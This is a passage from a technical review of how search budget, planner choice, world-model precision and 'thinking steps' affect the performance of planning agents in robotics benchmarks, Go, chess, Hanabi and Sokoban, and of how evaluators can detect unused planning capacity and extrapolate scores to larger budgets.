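Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, went somewhat further with LeWM, trying a dozen combinations of sequences and rounds, from 60 to 30,000 sequences per plan. They also trained a small controller that chooses actions without search. It uses LeWM's frozen encoder and takes about 20 minutes to train for each task.

| Task | LeWM with 9,000 sequences | Best of the dozen search settings | Controller without search |
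|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 82.5% | 90% | 84.2% |
| TwoRoom | 84.0% | 86% | 100% |
| Cube | 67.0% | 68% | 98.7% |
| Reacher | 70.3% | 76% | 99.7% |

The best search settings beat the standard one by 1 to 7.5 points, but this overstates the benefit of a larger budget. Each setting was tested on only 100 episodes, and the best of a dozen similar settings will usually score several points above average by luck. On Push-T, the best setting took 11.4 seconds per episode, about as long as the standard search of 9,000 sequences, so it probably didn't use the largest budget. More than tripling the standard search therefore seems to have helped little on any of the four tasks.

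On Cube, search levelled off at 68%, while the controller reached nearly 99% using the same encoder. LeWM's encoding of the images evidently contains enough information to solve almost every episode, even though CEM can't always find the right actions with it. The comparison somewhat favors the controller, which has its own weights and receives a new image before every action, while CEM's plan runs for 25 steps before the agent gets another image. Still, the level at which one planner's results plateau isn't necessarily the limit of the model it uses.

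The choice of planner can matter more than the budget. MPPI averages all the sampled sequences, giving the better ones more weight. It succeeded on Push-T only 61% of the time with the same budget of 9,000 sequences.

### Did the planner miss the plan or misjudge it?

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most informative experiment above the standard budget. To find out why planners fail, they built tasks from recorded demonstrations, so each task had a known solution. After a failure, they used the world model to score that solution. If it scored better than every plan CEM had tried, the search had failed to find it. Otherwise, at least one of CEM's plans had scored at least as well as the known solution, which the researchers call a scoring failure.

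On Push-T, search failures accounted for 29 of the 34 failures with one world model, DINO-WM, and 23 of the 28 with another, JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, a collection of robot-arm tasks, all 67 of DINO-WM's failures were scoring failures.

Jia and colleagues then gave CEM four times as many sequences per round:

| World model and tasks | Successes with standard search | With four times as much |
|---|---|---|
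| DINO-WM, Push-T | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | 68 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| DINO-WM, Metaworld | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 |
| JEPA-WM, Metaworld | 27 of 112 | 34 of 112 |

The DINO-WM results fit the diagnosis well. The JEPA-WM results are less clear because JEPA-WM gained more on Metaworld than on Push-T, though this could be chance (p = 0.21).

On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with better predicted scores in 108 of the 112 tasks, but the predicted improvements had almost no relation to the real ones. The problem lay in the model's predictions rather than the cost function. Applied to the images the robot actually reached, the cost function scored a successful plan better than a failed one 94% of the time. Applied to the model's predictions, it did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. A larger search with such a model mostly finds plans whose predicted results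 are better than their real ones.

When the search was the problem, a better starting point helped more than a larger budget. At the standard budget, DINO-WM solved 80 of the 96 Push-T episodes and JEPA-WM solved 79 when CEM's first round included 100 action sequences from similar demonstrations. Each had solved 70 when the search budget was quadrupled instead. A tester who raises only the number of sequences could therefore underestimate what the same world model can do with a better planner.

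The type of failure also depends on how precisely the model's weights are stored. Companies often round a network's weights to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Jia and colleagues did this to the part of DINO-WM that makes predictions and tested it on 32 Push-T tasks. At full precision, 2 of the planner's 9 failures were scoring failures. At 6 bits, 12 of its 15 failures were, and at 4 bits it failed all 32 tasks, 29 of them because of scoring. If search helps the full-precision model, a tester can't assume that it will also help a lower-precision version.

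V-JEPA 2-AC solved 80 of 90 short tasks in a simulated kitchen, and all of its failures were scoring failures. A robot that stood still would have solved 69. Most of the tasks involved moving the hand a few centimeters, so they are a weak test of how well V-JEPA 2-AC can plan.

### When the goal is too far away

The official Metaworld test used with these models puts the goal 100 steps away, but the planner searches only six model steps ahead, so even a very large search can't find a complete route. Jia and colleagues found that in all 44 failures under this setup, the cost function did not score the expert's first 30 actions as better than CEM's plans. Those actions were a good start, but they didn't yet make the scene look like the goal.

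In *LeWAM* (2026), LeWM used its full search budget of 9,000 sequences on Cube at four distances from the goal. It succeeded every time at the shortest distance and at most 4% of the time at the other three. LeWAM, the agent the paper introduces, succeeded at least 80% of the time at every distance. It starts from a few plans and improves them step by step. On Push-T, using more than about eight plans and five improvement steps brought no further gain.

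*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) attributes LeWM's failures on TwoRoom to the cost function. The straight-line distance to the goal is a poor guide to the route when the agent must first go through a door. Jia and colleagues report that replacing the cost function fixed most of the failures with distant goals. A tester who sees no benefit from more sequences on such a task should also try a greater planning depth and a different way of scoring plans, since either may be limiting the agent.

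### World-in-World and very small budgets

Some world models generate complete videos, so each prediction takes a lot of compute. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how useful such models are to an agent that acts on their predictions. In one test, the agent had to identify a partly hidden object in a 3D scan of a building and could move around to get a better view. A vision-language model suggested where to go, the video model predicted what the agent would see there, and the agent used these predictions to choose its next move.

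The agent's success rate using SVD, a video model that the researchers had trained further on examples of movement, rose from 53.4% with an average of 3 predictions per episode to 61.0% with 11, or 42 more successes in 551 episodes. Without a world model, the same agent succeeded 50.3% of the time. Episodes with SVD lasted about five steps, so even the larger budget allowed only about two predictions per step. The success rate was still rising at 11 predictions, the largest number tested.

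Better planning may not explain all of this gain. The agent also used the predicted views as evidence when it named the object, so some of the extra predictions may have improved its answer without changing its route.

The benefit was much smaller when the agent controlled a robot arm. The best video model raised success from 44.5% to 46.5%, and several others made no difference or lowered it slightly. Zhang and colleagues think this is because contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of viewpoint. They didn't vary the number of predictions on the arm tasks, so a larger budget might have helped there too, but inaccurate predictions make this less likely.

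### Computation inside each imagined step

A budget counted in sequences also leaves out how much computation the model uses to predict each step. *DeepJEPA* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model that can update each predicted state up to four times before predicting the next one. Every update uses the same weights, so users can change the number of updates after training. Going from one update per step to four quadruples the number of updates in a plan but doesn't change its budget in sequences.

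The researchers compared fixed numbers of updates with an adaptive version that decides at each step whether to continue. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes:

| Updates per imagined step | Reacher | One cube | Two cubes | Three cubes | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0 | 79.3 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 83.3 | 78.0 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 10.4 |
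| 4 | 82.7 | 78.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 9.8 |
| Adaptive | 85.3 | 79.3 | 74.0 | 77.3 | 11.6 |

Making four updates at every step never beat making one. The adaptive version scored up to 3.3 points higher than the best fixed number of updates, while averaging 1.00 to 1.26 updates per step. However, for each of the first four tasks, Jin and colleagues tried five settings of its stopping rule and reported the best one, and they used the same episodes to choose the setting and measure the result. With three cubes, the five settings averaged 74.3%, almost the same as the 74.0% for a single update. The adaptive version's advantage may therefore be mostly luck.

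The model used its extra updates at sensible times. In Push-T, it revised about 1% of its predictions just before the pusher touched the block and 9% at the moment of contact, when the motion becomes harder to predict.

An extra update often has no effect on the plan because CEM uses the costs only to decide which sequences to keep. Suppose it keeps the best 30 of 300 sequences, and the costs of the 30th and 31st differ by 0.02. If the update changes every sequence's cost by less than 0.01, CEM keeps the same 30 and the next round starts from the same distribution. In the Reacher and cube tasks, 93% to 99% of episodes had the same outcome with four updates as with one.

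Other systems besides DeepJEPA have a hidden setting of this kind. *Qantara* (2026) describes a model that needs four passes through its network for every imagined step, so a standard round of 300 five-step sequences takes 6,000 passes instead of 1,500. For video models, *Can Test-Time Scaling Improve World Foundation Model?* (2025) reports that extra computation at test time can let a small model match or beat a much larger one in prediction quality. A tester who counts only simulations or sequences would miss these differences.

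### How time limits change the budget

A simulation can be paused while the agent plans, but a real robot may have only a fraction of a second to plan. Maes and colleagues report that LeWM can complete a plan in under a second. Nguyen and colleagues tested LeWM on an NVIDIA L4, a modest data-center chip. It averaged about 10.5 seconds per TwoRoom episode of up to 50 steps, or about 0.2 seconds per step, and almost all of that time went to planning. The controller without search took about 0.005 seconds per step.

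Average time per step can hide long pauses. On an H100, a much faster chip, Qantara's planner averaged 0.40 seconds per step on Cube, versus 0.02 seconds when the agent chose its actions directly. But it planned only once every 25 steps, so each round of planning, for five simulated robots at once, must have taken about 10 seconds. A robot that has to catch a falling object can't pause that long, even if it then acts instantly for the next 24 steps.

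Some newer planners are far faster because they don't use a large set of candidate plans. *WA-JEPA* (2026) describes a planner that improves a single plan in four stages, taking about 32 milliseconds. On Push-T, this planner succeeded 96% of the time and needed 51 billion arithmetic operations per plan, compared with 2,748 billion for LeWM's CEM search.

If the agent has a fixed time limit, anything that speeds up planning also gives it a larger search budget. Li and colleagues timed Fast-LeWM on Push-T with and without caching of the encoded observation and goal:

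| Sequences per plan | Seconds without caching | Seconds with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 2,400 | 3.46 | 1.71 |
| 4,500 | 6.25 | 2.63 |
| 9,000 | 11.47 | 4.68 |

These times are for a batch of episodes, so a single robot would probably wait less. With a limit of 4.7 seconds, the planner could score roughly 3,300 sequences without caching and 9,000 with it. With a limit of 11.5 seconds, caching would raise the budget from 9,000 to about 24,000, if each additional round takes as long as the later ones in the table. At that budget, the agent would be searching well beyond the range that Li and colleagues tested, even with the same weights and time limit.

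A more efficient world model can have a larger effect. LeWM plans up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM because it represents each image with about 200 times fewer pieces of data. Faster chips also help, but they may increase some parts of the search more than others. A chip can score all the sequences in a round at once, but each round must wait for the previous one to finish. More parallel capacity therefore mainly allows more sequences per round, and fitting in more rounds requires a chip that finishes each one sooner.

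A faster computer won't always make the agent better. On Cube, PRISM spent 10.9 seconds planning per episode with 600 sequences per plan and 34.3 seconds with 9,000. If an operator limited planning to 11 seconds per episode, a computer about three times as fast would let PRISM use 9,000 sequences. In Li and colleagues' 100-episode comparison of budgets, PRISM succeeded 92% of the time with 600 sequences and 85% with 9,000. The difference could be due to chance, but using the faster computer to search more sequences might well make the robot slightly worse at its task.

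## Can a tester tell that an agent has unused planning capacity?

A tester can prove that an agent has unused planning capacity by giving it more search and watching its score rise. Proving that it has none is much harder, because a network that never searches can play almost as well as one that does, and someone may be able to add a planner to it later. How much a tester can find out also depends on access. Some agents have a planner whose budget the tester can change, some run a planner behind an interface that returns only actions, and some come without a planner, though their weights might work with one.

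With KataGo, a tester can raise the search limits in the settings file and replay the match, after checking that no other limit, such as a cap on depth, restricts the search.

### Clues from time and energy

If the tester sees only actions, response time is the most obvious clue. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, timed a small Go network, with about 2 million parameters, at several search budgets:

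| Simulations per move | Seconds per move |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0007 |
| 16 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.70 |
| 800 | 1.39 |

Each simulation takes about 1.7 milliseconds, so a tester who knows the network and the chip can estimate the budget from the response time. Without knowing either, a tester can't tell whether a 1.39-second response came from 800 simulations or from a single pass through a network about 2,000 times as slow.

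Response times can also mislead in the other direction. A program that keeps searching during its opponent's turn, as KataGo can, may answer instantly after a long search. An operator can also delay every answer so that moves with and without search take equally long.

How an agent's response time varies between positions may be more informative than its average. A single pass through a network usually takes the same time in every position, whereas many planners stop early when one action is clearly best, so much longer pauses in difficult positions suggest search. Equal times are weak evidence against search, since a planner that runs a fixed number of simulations also takes about the same time in every position.

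An energy meter would detect a search during the opponent's turn and could distinguish real computation from an idle delay. But the tester would need access to the machine, and a high reading could come from a large network rather than a search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess network with 270 million parameters that plays without search. The network rates each legal move separately, so a position with 30 legal moves takes 30 passes. Judging by parameter counts, those passes require about five times as much arithmetic as the 800-simulation Go search.

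In the best timing test, the tester sets the time allowed per move. If an agent plays better with ten seconds per move than with one, it can use extra computation. If it plays the same, it may have no planner, or its planner may not adjust to the time limit. It may also have searched more and chosen the same moves, as the two-action agent did at every budget from 25 to 200 simulations.

### Can a tester recognize search from the moves?

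Positions that seem to require looking ahead are a natural but potentially unreliable test for a hidden planner, as Ruoss and colleagues' results show. They took 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish score every legal move in every position, producing 15.3 billion scores. Their network learned to predict these scores, and it plays the move with the highest predicted score. Against humans on the chess site Lichess, it reached a blitz rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level.

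The researchers also gave 10,000 chess puzzles to AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero (an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero) and their own network. A puzzle counted as solved only if the agent found every move of the solution. The Elo ratings come from a separate tournament among the agents.

| Agent | Search | Puzzles solved | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | none | 95.4% | 2,299 |
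| AlphaZero, policy network | none | 56.1% | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero, value network | one move ahead | 82.0% | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero, full program | 400 simulations | 95.6% | 2,470 |
| Leela, policy network | none | 88.6% | 2,292 |
| Leela, value network | one move ahead | 95.9% | 2,418 |
| Leela, full program | 400 simulations | 99.6% | 2,858 |

Three of these agents solved between 95% and 96% of the puzzles. One didn't search, one compared only the positions after its next move, and one ran 400 simulations. The differences between their scores are small enough to be due to chance. Memorization can't explain the result of the network that didn't search, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

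A score close to 100% is better evidence of search. Every agent that solved more than 99% of these puzzles, including two versions of Stockfish, used search, and no agent without a deeper search solved more than 96%. That 96% limit applies only to these puzzles and networks, and a better network could exceed it without a deeper search.

A tester can't infer unused capacity from the ratings either. Without search, Leela's policy network and Ruoss and colleagues' network are equally strong within the margin of error. Leela gains 566 Elo from 400 simulations. Nobody has published how much the other network would gain, and a tester can't calculate it from games played without search.

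A tester can't reliably tell from an agent's style of play whether it is searching. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports an experiment with Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The researchers trained a policy to imitate human players, then added a search that penalizes moves the policy considers unlikely. The agent's scores improved greatly, but its moves matched those of human players as often as before or slightly more often, so a tester looking for inhuman moves would have missed the search.

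### Adding search to a Go agent that never used it

An agent that ships without a planner has no search for a tester to detect, but its weights may still support one. Ota and colleagues tested this with KLENT, a training method that uses no search. Instead of having the policy network copy a search's choices, KLENT calculates an improved policy $\pi'$ directly from the current policy $\pi$ and the network's estimate $Q(a)$ of how good each action $a$ is:

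$$\pi'(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(a)+\beta\ln\pi(a)}{\alpha+\beta}\right), \qquad \alpha = 0.03,\; \beta = 0.1$$

If two moves are equally likely under the current policy and one has a $Q$ that is 0.1 higher, that move becomes about 2.2 times as likely as the other. The policy network then learns to copy $\pi'$.

After training agents this way on 9×9 Go, the researchers added an off-the-shelf tree search without changing the weights. The search needed a value for each position, which KLENT's network doesn't provide. They calculated one by averaging the action values, weighted by the policy:

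$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

KLENT played Go with budgets from 0 to 800 simulations per move against a ready-made agent that always used 800. It became stronger as its budget grew, and at 800 simulations it won 89% of its games. Gumbel AlphaZero and AlphaZero, which were trained with search on the same training budget as KLENT, won 37% and 7% against this opponent.

KLENT also won 89% of its games when neither side searched, so search helped it about as much as it helped the opponent. AlphaZero's win rate fell from 34% without search to 7% with it, which means its deficit grew from about 115 Elo to about 450. By this rough comparison, KLENT, which had never used search, gained about 330 Elo more from it than AlphaZero, which had trained with it.

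A tester can't assume that an agent is unable to use a planner just because it trained without one. But the comparison doesn't show that training without search is better in general, because AlphaZero had spent much of its training budget on search and was still far from its full strength. With six times as much training, it won 83% of its games without search, up from 34%.

KLENT with search also won 81 of 100 games against Pachi, a strong outside program. KLENT ran 2,000 simulations per move, which took about two seconds, while Pachi ran 10,000. Pachi's rating on a popular Go server would put it among the top 1% of players there.

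### Hanabi: search on top of a fixed policy

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) added search to several finished Hanabi agents. In Hanabi, the players build five stacks of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see each other's cards but not their own, so they have to give each other hints.

The search considers only the agent's next action. For each possible action, it samples hands that fit everything the agent has seen and simulates the rest of the game with every player following the original policy. It then picks the action with the best average score. It needs no value function because every simulated game runs to the end.

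The table shows how often each pair of agents achieved a perfect score:

| Original policy | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written rules) | 29.6% | 59.1% | 64.8% |
| DQN (learned) | 46.8% | 63.5% | 67.7% |
| SAD (learned) | 56.1% | 71.1% | 75.5% |

SmartBot has no neural network, yet looking one move ahead doubled its share of perfect games. Its average score rose only from 22.99 to 24.21, so a tester who looked only at averages would have seen a much less striking change.

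The researchers also trained a network, CloneBot, to imitate SmartBot with search. Without search, CloneBot achieved a perfect score in 40.6% of its games, which was better than SmartBot without search but well short of the 59.1% that SmartBot achieved with it. Adding search to CloneBot raised its share to 64.6%. A policy trained to imitate an agent that searches can therefore still gain a lot from search.

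Lerer and colleagues proved a limit on how much this kind of search can hurt. If the search runs $N$ simulated games per move, then

$$V_{\text{search}} - V_{\text{original}} \;\ge\; -\frac{2\,T\,\Delta\,|A|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $T$ is the maximum length of the game, $\Delta$ is the range of possible scores and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The possible harm shrinks to zero as the budget grows, which isn't true of a search with a faulty model. But the guarantee is very loose. In a game of 60 moves with 20 possible actions and scores from 0 to 25, it would take 3.6 billion simulated games per move to guarantee a loss of at most one point. The actual search used about 150,000 for an entire game when one player searched, and it helped every policy tested.

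It still took a lot of computation, about two hours on one processor core per game, or 90 core-hours when both players searched. That may be too much for an evaluator testing thousands of games, but a user playing one important game might be able to run it.

### What an added planner needs

An added planner needs a model or simulator of the agent's environment. For Go, chess and Hanabi, a programmer can write one from the rules of the game. There is no complete set of rules for a household robot's surroundings, so someone would first need to build a simulator or train a world model. That obstacle can disappear suddenly if someone publishes a good simulator.

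The planner also has to evaluate the futures it finds. KLENT's search used a value calculated from the network's other outputs, and the Hanabi search played each game to the end. A value function that works in ordinary play may fail during a search, as it did when Hamrick and colleagues used breadth-first search with MuZero.

Finally, most planners need a policy to guide them, which is usually the easiest requirement to meet because an agent that can already act has one. The move ratings from Ruoss and colleagues' network could serve as both a policy and a value function, though searching with the network would be slow because it needs about 30 passes to rate all the moves in one position.

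Hidden information adds further requirements. The Hanabi search requires the probability of every hand the player might hold and the exact policy the other players follow. When several players searched independently, each wrongly assuming that the others were following the original policy, they played poorly. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) describes a search that uses learned, approximate probabilities instead of exact ones, which makes search practical in more games.

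An added planner may change the agent's weights. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes a Hanabi agent that briefly retrains its policy for the current situation before each move. It can look three moves ahead in 88 seconds. Its advantage over Lerer and colleagues' search was larger in a harder version of the game, probably because the original policy was already very strong in the normal version. An evaluator who assumes fixed weights would miss this kind of planning.

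### Recurrent agents that use extra steps

Some networks have no separate planner but can still use extra computation. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained such networks to play Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Their design, DRC, is recurrent, so the network keeps a memory from one step to the next. A DRC(3,3) network has three layers and runs through them three times before each action.

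A tester can't raise a simulation count here, but can instead block the agent's actions for a few steps at the start of a level. The board doesn't change during these steps, but the network keeps receiving the same position and updating its memory. Researchers call these "thinking steps".

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the experiment with their own DRC agents, as did *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The gains below are in percentage points, on levels of medium difficulty:

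| Study | Network | Thinking steps | Gain in levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues | DRC | up to 10 | about 5 |
| Guez and colleagues | simpler recurrent network | up to 10 | none |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | DRC(3,3) | 6 | 4.7 |
| *Interpreting Emergent Planning* | DRC(9,1) | 5 | 5.3 |
| *Interpreting Emergent Planning* | DRC(1,9) | 5 | 0.8 |

Taufeeque and colleagues' agent normally solved 76.6% of these levels, so six thinking steps eliminated about a fifth of its failures. With more than 16 steps, its success rate fell slightly. The improvement a test can detect depends heavily on the choice of levels. The same agent already solved 99.3% of the easier levels in the standard test set, so extra thinking could have added at most 0.7 percentage points there.

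Thinking steps mostly prevented hasty mistakes. On the levels the agent solved only with thinking steps, it would otherwise have pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can make the rest of the puzzle impossible.

The agent had also learned to give itself more time to compute by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box. It usually did this within the first five steps of a level, even though each step reduced its reward. Giving it six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. Agents trained with a smaller penalty for standing still replaced many of their circles with waiting. A tester who sees only actions can spot this circling, which is a good reason to try thinking steps.

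Finding a plan inside a network doesn't show that the network would benefit from more time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the agent's planned box movements from its memory, and it predicted them up to 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. But they could read plans almost as well from a ResNet, which has no memory between steps and so cannot use thinking steps.

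The studies also disagree about what the DRC agents do with the time. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* describes something close to a search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent compares several plans and picks the best, but they have low confidence in this conclusion. For a tester, the measured gain matters more than which description is right.

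A tester who relies on thinking steps can also greatly underestimate what an added planner would achieve. Guez and colleagues collected hard levels that a trained DRC(3,3) agent had failed ten times each. A large DRC(9,1) network solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by DRC(1,1), one of the smallest networks in the study, solved 94%, but took 10 hours.

### What to ask the developer

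Most of the uncertainty comes from facts that the developer already knows. A tester should request at least the following:

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every setting that affects computation per decision, with the values used in testing and the highest values allowed in use | The score applies only to the tested settings |
| Whether the agent trained with search, and with how much | The policy may have absorbed some of the benefit, though CloneBot still had more to gain |
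| What the network outputs (policy, state values, action values) | These determine which planners someone could add |
| Whether an accurate simulator or world model exists, and who can get it | Most planners are useless without one |
| Whether the network keeps a memory between steps | If so, the tester can try thinking steps |
| Network size, hardware, caching and any search between turns | The tester can then estimate a search budget from response times |
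| Who will be able to copy the weights or query the agent freely | These people could add a planner after the test |

The developer's answers about training are the easiest to misread. "Trained without search" describes KLENT, Ruoss and colleagues' chess network and the DRC agents. But KLENT gained a lot from an added tree search, the chess network learned from the results of Stockfish's searches, and the DRC agents can use extra time without any planner. The developer should also say where the training data came from and whether anyone has tried adding search.

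Without this information, a tester can still learn something by varying the time limit or, if the environment can be paused, by inserting thinking steps. Both experiments should include tasks that the agent often fails.

If the rules of the task are known, the tester can add a planner without seeing the agent's weights. Lerer and colleagues' search requires only the original policy's actions in simulated games, which an interface that returns actions can provide. The tester tries each possible action in a simulator, lets the agent play out the rest of the game and compares the results. With 20 possible actions, 100 simulated games for each and 25 moves left to play, one decision takes about 50,000 queries. That may be too many to repeat throughout a whole game but practical for a few dozen important positions.

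If the agent does better in any of these experiments, it has unused capacity, and the improvement is a lower bound on that capacity. If it doesn't, the tester has ruled out gains only from the kinds of extra planning they tried. A DRC agent that gains nothing from 16 extra thinking steps might still solve many more levels with a tree search.

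## How can an evaluator bound performance at budgets it cannot run?

An evaluator can estimate how well an agent would do with more search than the evaluator can run, but only a known ceiling, such as perfect play, gives a firm upper limit. All other methods rely on assumptions about untested budgets, and those assumptions sometimes fail. Using several methods and reporting the assumption behind each number is therefore safer.

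### Raising the budget until the curve flattens

The simplest method is to keep doubling the budget until the score stops rising, then assume it will stay level. The two-action agent from the first section violates this assumption, since its choice changes only after a long plateau. Another setting, such as a depth limit, can also cause a plateau.

Real gains can be too small to notice. If each doubling of the budget adds 10 Elo and the ratings are accurate to within 50 points, budgets one doubling apart will look equal, yet a hundredfold increase would add about 66 points. Testing two budgets that are far apart, with many games at each, reveals more than testing several that are close together.

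A tester without enough compute to play whole games at a large budget can test that budget on single decisions. Braun found that the chess network chose the same move with 600 simulations as with 10,000 in only 72.4% of positions. If an agent makes 52 moves per game, a 100-game match takes 5,200 searches, about 17 times as many as a sample of 300 positions.

If the larger search never changes the agent's choice, it can't change the result. But even if none of the 300 choices changes, up to 1% of all choices might (with 95% confidence), and at that rate about 40% of 52-move games would include at least one changed choice. If some choices do change, the tester doesn't know whether they got better. For example, INTACT's first actions on Push-T differed in every episode between two budgets that had the same success rate.

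Evaluators can play whole games faster by running simulations in parallel. In Braun's tests with 1,000 simulations per move, running 16 at a time made matches about 11 times as fast and lowered the rating by 45 points, which was within the margin of error. With only 100 simulations per move, running them in parallel lowered the rating by about 235 points. The method therefore works best at large budgets, where testers need it most, though it may slightly understate the agent's strength.

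### Extending the curve

Another option is to fit a curve to the measured scores and extend it. Suppose an agent has these ratings:

| Simulations | Rating | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1000 | |
| 100 | 1080 | 80 |
| 200 | 1150 | 70 |
| 400 | 1210 | 60 |
| 800 | 1260 | 50 |

The tester wants to know the rating at 80,000 simulations, which is 100 times the last budget, or 6.64 more doublings. The answer depends on what happens to the gains:

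| Assumption | Total further gain | Rating at 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains shrink by 10 per doubling until they reach zero | 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 100 | 1360 |
| Each gain is a sixth smaller than the one before | about 175 | about 1435 |
| Every doubling adds 50 | 6.64 × 50 = 332 | about 1590 |

The choice of assumption matters a lot, because an agent rated 1590 would have an expected score of 79% against one rated 1360. Evaluators usually choose by hiding the last measurement and checking which rule predicts it best. Here, the same three kinds of rule, applied to the first four ratings, predict 1260, 1261 and 1270 for the fifth. These predictions are too close to distinguish in any realistic match, even though the rules differ by 230 points at 80,000 simulations.

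The last slope gives an upper bound if each doubling continues to add no more than the one before it. Each further doubling then adds at most 50, so the rating can't exceed 1592.

A sigmoid curve, like those Jones found in Hex, bends upward on its lower part. Suppose an agent's rating rises from 1000 to 2000 along the following curve, where $n$ is the number of simulations:

$$1000 + \frac{1000}{1+e^{-\log_2(n/12{,}800)}}$$

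From 50 to 800 simulations, the ratings are 1000, 1001, 1002, 1007 and 1018. Extending the last slope predicts a rating of 1093 at 80,000 simulations, but the true rating is 1934. With ordinary measurement error, the five ratings would look like a plateau, so the first method would fail too. Steadily shrinking gains suggest that the steep part is over, but a second rise is still possible.

Even when the curve bends downward, a noisy last slope is a poor basis for a bound. Braun ran one network against a fixed opponent at several budgets from 200 to 1,600 simulations. Converted to Elo, the gains over the last three budget increases were 52, 82 and 106 per doubling, which would suggest that search was becoming more useful. Braun fitted a trend of about 81 Elo per doubling and considers it more credible than any single step.

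Using a longer stretch of the curve gives a safer bound. In the invented case, the average gain over all four doublings is 65. If the curve keeps bending downward, later doublings can't add more than this average. Extending the curve at the average gain gives 1,692, which looks like a looser bound than the 1,592 from the last gain. But if each rating has an independent 95% margin of 50 points, the upper end of the estimate is about 1,845 using the average gain and about 2,090 using the last gain.

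Braun's final ratings provide a test of the three rules. The rating rose by 469 points from 100 to 1,000 simulations and by 189 from 1,000 to 10,000, where it reached 3,114. For 100,000 simulations, a constant slope predicts 3,303, gains that shrink by the same proportion predict 3,190, and gains that shrink by the same amount predict no improvement. The measured rating was 3,251, so the constant slope held as an upper bound and both rules with shrinking gains were too low.

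### Broken Neural Scaling Laws

A more flexible formula can follow curves that change direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose one that allows any number of bends, or "breaks". With a single break, it is

$$y = a + \frac{b}{x^{p}\,\bigl[1+(x/d)^{1/s}\bigr]^{qs}}$$

where $y$ is the score and $x$ is the quantity that varies, such as the search budget. With logarithmic axes and $a = 0$, the curve looks like two nearly straight lines joined by the break. The first line has a slope of $-p$. The break occurs at $x = d$ and lowers the slope by $q$, and a smaller $s$ makes it sharper. The constant $b$ sets the height of the curve, and $a$ is the limit that the score approaches if the curve levels off. Each further break adds another bracket to the denominator, with its own $d$, $q$ and $s$.

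The researchers fitted this formula to one of Jones's Hex agents, a network with two layers of 128 neurons, using its ratings with smaller search trees. The formula accurately predicted the agent's ratings with larger trees.

This is encouraging, but the prediction can't have extended very far. The data end at 512 nodes, and a formula with one break has six constants to estimate. If the measurements were one doubling apart, there were ten of them. Estimating the constants would take at least six, leaving at most four to predict, so the extrapolation was at most 16-fold. A tester who wants to extrapolate 100-fold has less evidence to rely on.

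Caballero and colleagues also compared their formula with four older ones on tasks where the amount of training data varied. Theirs extrapolated best on 50 of 72 image-classification tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. They think some of its failures occurred because the measurements ended near or before a break.

Researchers tested whether a formula could predict the learning curve of a network trained to add four-digit numbers. The network began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, and the formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the data included runs with at least 720 examples. Even with noiseless simulated data, the measurements had to reach 415 examples. They conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

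### Replacing the learned model with the true simulator

If errors in the learned model limit an agent, an evaluator could use its score with the true simulator as an upper bound. This bound holds only if the planner performs at least as well with the true simulator as it would with an imperfect model and any amount of search.

In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) show that success with the true simulator is not always an upper bound on success with a learned model at the same search budget. They gave LeWM's planner the true simulator but kept the same cost function and search budget. Success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on Cube but fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on TwoRoom. They then returned to the learned model and guided its search with a second network trained on demonstrations. With the same budget, success was 94.7% on Cube and 99.2% on TwoRoom, well above the true simulator's results.

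The simulator didn't help more because the search rarely found a good plan. In 127 of the 139 failures on Cube and 86 of the 87 on TwoRoom, none of the candidates that the researchers logged would have reached the goal. More search could fix this. If one random action sequence in 100,000 reaches the goal, 9,000 random sequences have a 9% chance of including one, while 900,000 almost certainly will. (CEM refines its sequences, so its odds would differ.)

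The cost function matters too. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that the simulator lowered success on TwoRoom by 5 to 8 points when the cost function was the usual straight-line distance to the goal. With the paper's own cost function, the simulator raised success on Cube and Push-T by 7 to 24 points.

True simulators are often slow, which limits how much search a tester can run with them. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a planner with the true simulator could run only 1,000 samples, too few to solve every task. Planning with learned models was about 10,000 times as fast, so they could check around 10 million plans in the time the simulator takes to check 1,000.

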